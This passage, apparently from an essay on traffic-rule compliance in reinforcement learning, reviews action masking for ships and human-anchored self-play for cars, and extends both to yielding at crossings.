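Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, remove unlawful actions from the agent's choices instead of penalising them. Their ship has 49 actions, most of which combine an acceleration with a turning rate. A state machine similar to the one for yielding records which duty applies and which actions the ship may take.

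A ship with no duty can choose any normal action, but a stand-on ship can only keep its course and speed. If the ship has to give way, the code builds sequences of manoeuvres up to 200 seconds long. It permits a turn only if the turn leads to a sequence that avoids the other ship and ends the collision course. An emergency controller takes over if the other ship could hit this one within three minutes through any movement that is physically possible in the model.

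In tests on critical encounters, ships with restricted actions always complied with the formal rules, never collided, and still reached their goals at a high rate. Ships trained with only a collision penalty, or with both a collision penalty and a traffic-rule penalty, often broke the rules and collided even after training. Restricting the actions also kept the ship compliant while it was learning, which no penalty can do.

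The guarantee holds when there is only one other ship and no fixed obstacle, the sensors make no errors, and no duty applies at the start. The code verifies a normal give-way manoeuvre on the assumption that the other ship will keep its course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that the emergency controller minimises the risk of a collision, because the regulations do not define what minimising that risk means. The proof therefore covers compliance with the formal rules but not the absence of collisions, which was observed in tests.

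A car could use the same method at a zebra crossing. While a pedestrian was in the lane, the code would remove every action that left the car unable to stop in time. But the code would have to intervene before the duty began, because a car that is already too close and too fast has no lawful action left. To guarantee precedence to someone who might step out at any moment, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² could travel no faster than 3.5 m/s one metre before the crossing. This limit is close to the standard in *Kozimor v Adey*, and it would make the car crawl past everyone standing near a kerb.

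Restricting the car's actions stops it from breaking the rule and accepting the penalty, so the size of the penalty no longer matters. The car could still avoid the formal rule by preventing the situation that triggers it. It could also exploit weaknesses in the predictions about other road users.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

A designer can show the agent how people perform the manoeuvre instead of defining it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars by self-play with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also trained a second policy, the anchor, to imitate a small amount of recorded driving. During self-play, they penalised a car if its action probabilities departed too far from the anchor's.

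They then tested the cars among recorded traffic in 10,000 new scenarios. Without an anchor, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of them. With an anchor based on 30 minutes of driving, this fell to 0.7%, and with three hours, to 0.6%. A rival method that mainly imitates recordings had a rate of 1.6%, even after training on 52 days of driving. But the self-play car left the road more often with the 30-minute anchor, in 1.4% of scenarios compared with 0.6% without an anchor.

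In one example, the car without an anchor squeezes through narrow gaps while the anchored car waits for others to pass. This looks like yielding, but the researchers did not measure how often the cars met a legal duty to yield. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so a car that failed to wait was more likely to hit somebody than it would be among people who could react.

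The anchor influences every action, so the agent can't avoid it by staying out of a trigger zone. It might have discouraged the Tartu cars from entering the oncoming lane, since people rarely do so to pass a red light. But once a car is somewhere the recorded drivers never went, the anchor is based on little relevant data. Its influence is also limited, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

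People also fail to yield, and an agent that copies them may learn to do the same. Cornelisse and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training the anchor only on the data-collection car, whose driving they considered the best in the dataset. That car's driving may still differ from what the law requires.

Their method can even resist full compliance. Suppose the recorded drivers yield in 80% of encounters and the agent yields with probability p. If each encounter involves a single choice, the measure of how far the agent has departed from the anchor is

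$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{p} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{1-p}$$

This measure is 0 when the agent yields 80% of the time, as the recorded drivers did, and 0.43 when it yields 99% of the time. It is infinite if the agent always yields, because the recorded drivers sometimes did not. With a weight of 0.1 on this measure and a 1-point penalty for failing to yield, the best policy still fails to yield in 1.8% of encounters, ignoring any time the agent saves by not yielding. Raising the penalty to 10 points reduces the failure rate to 0.2%.

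A better remedy is to discard any clips in which the driver fails to yield. Thirty minutes of driving is about 200 of the dataset's nine-second clips, so one person could watch them all. With so few clips, there may be hardly any pedestrians waiting at crossings, and the designer may have to record more examples.
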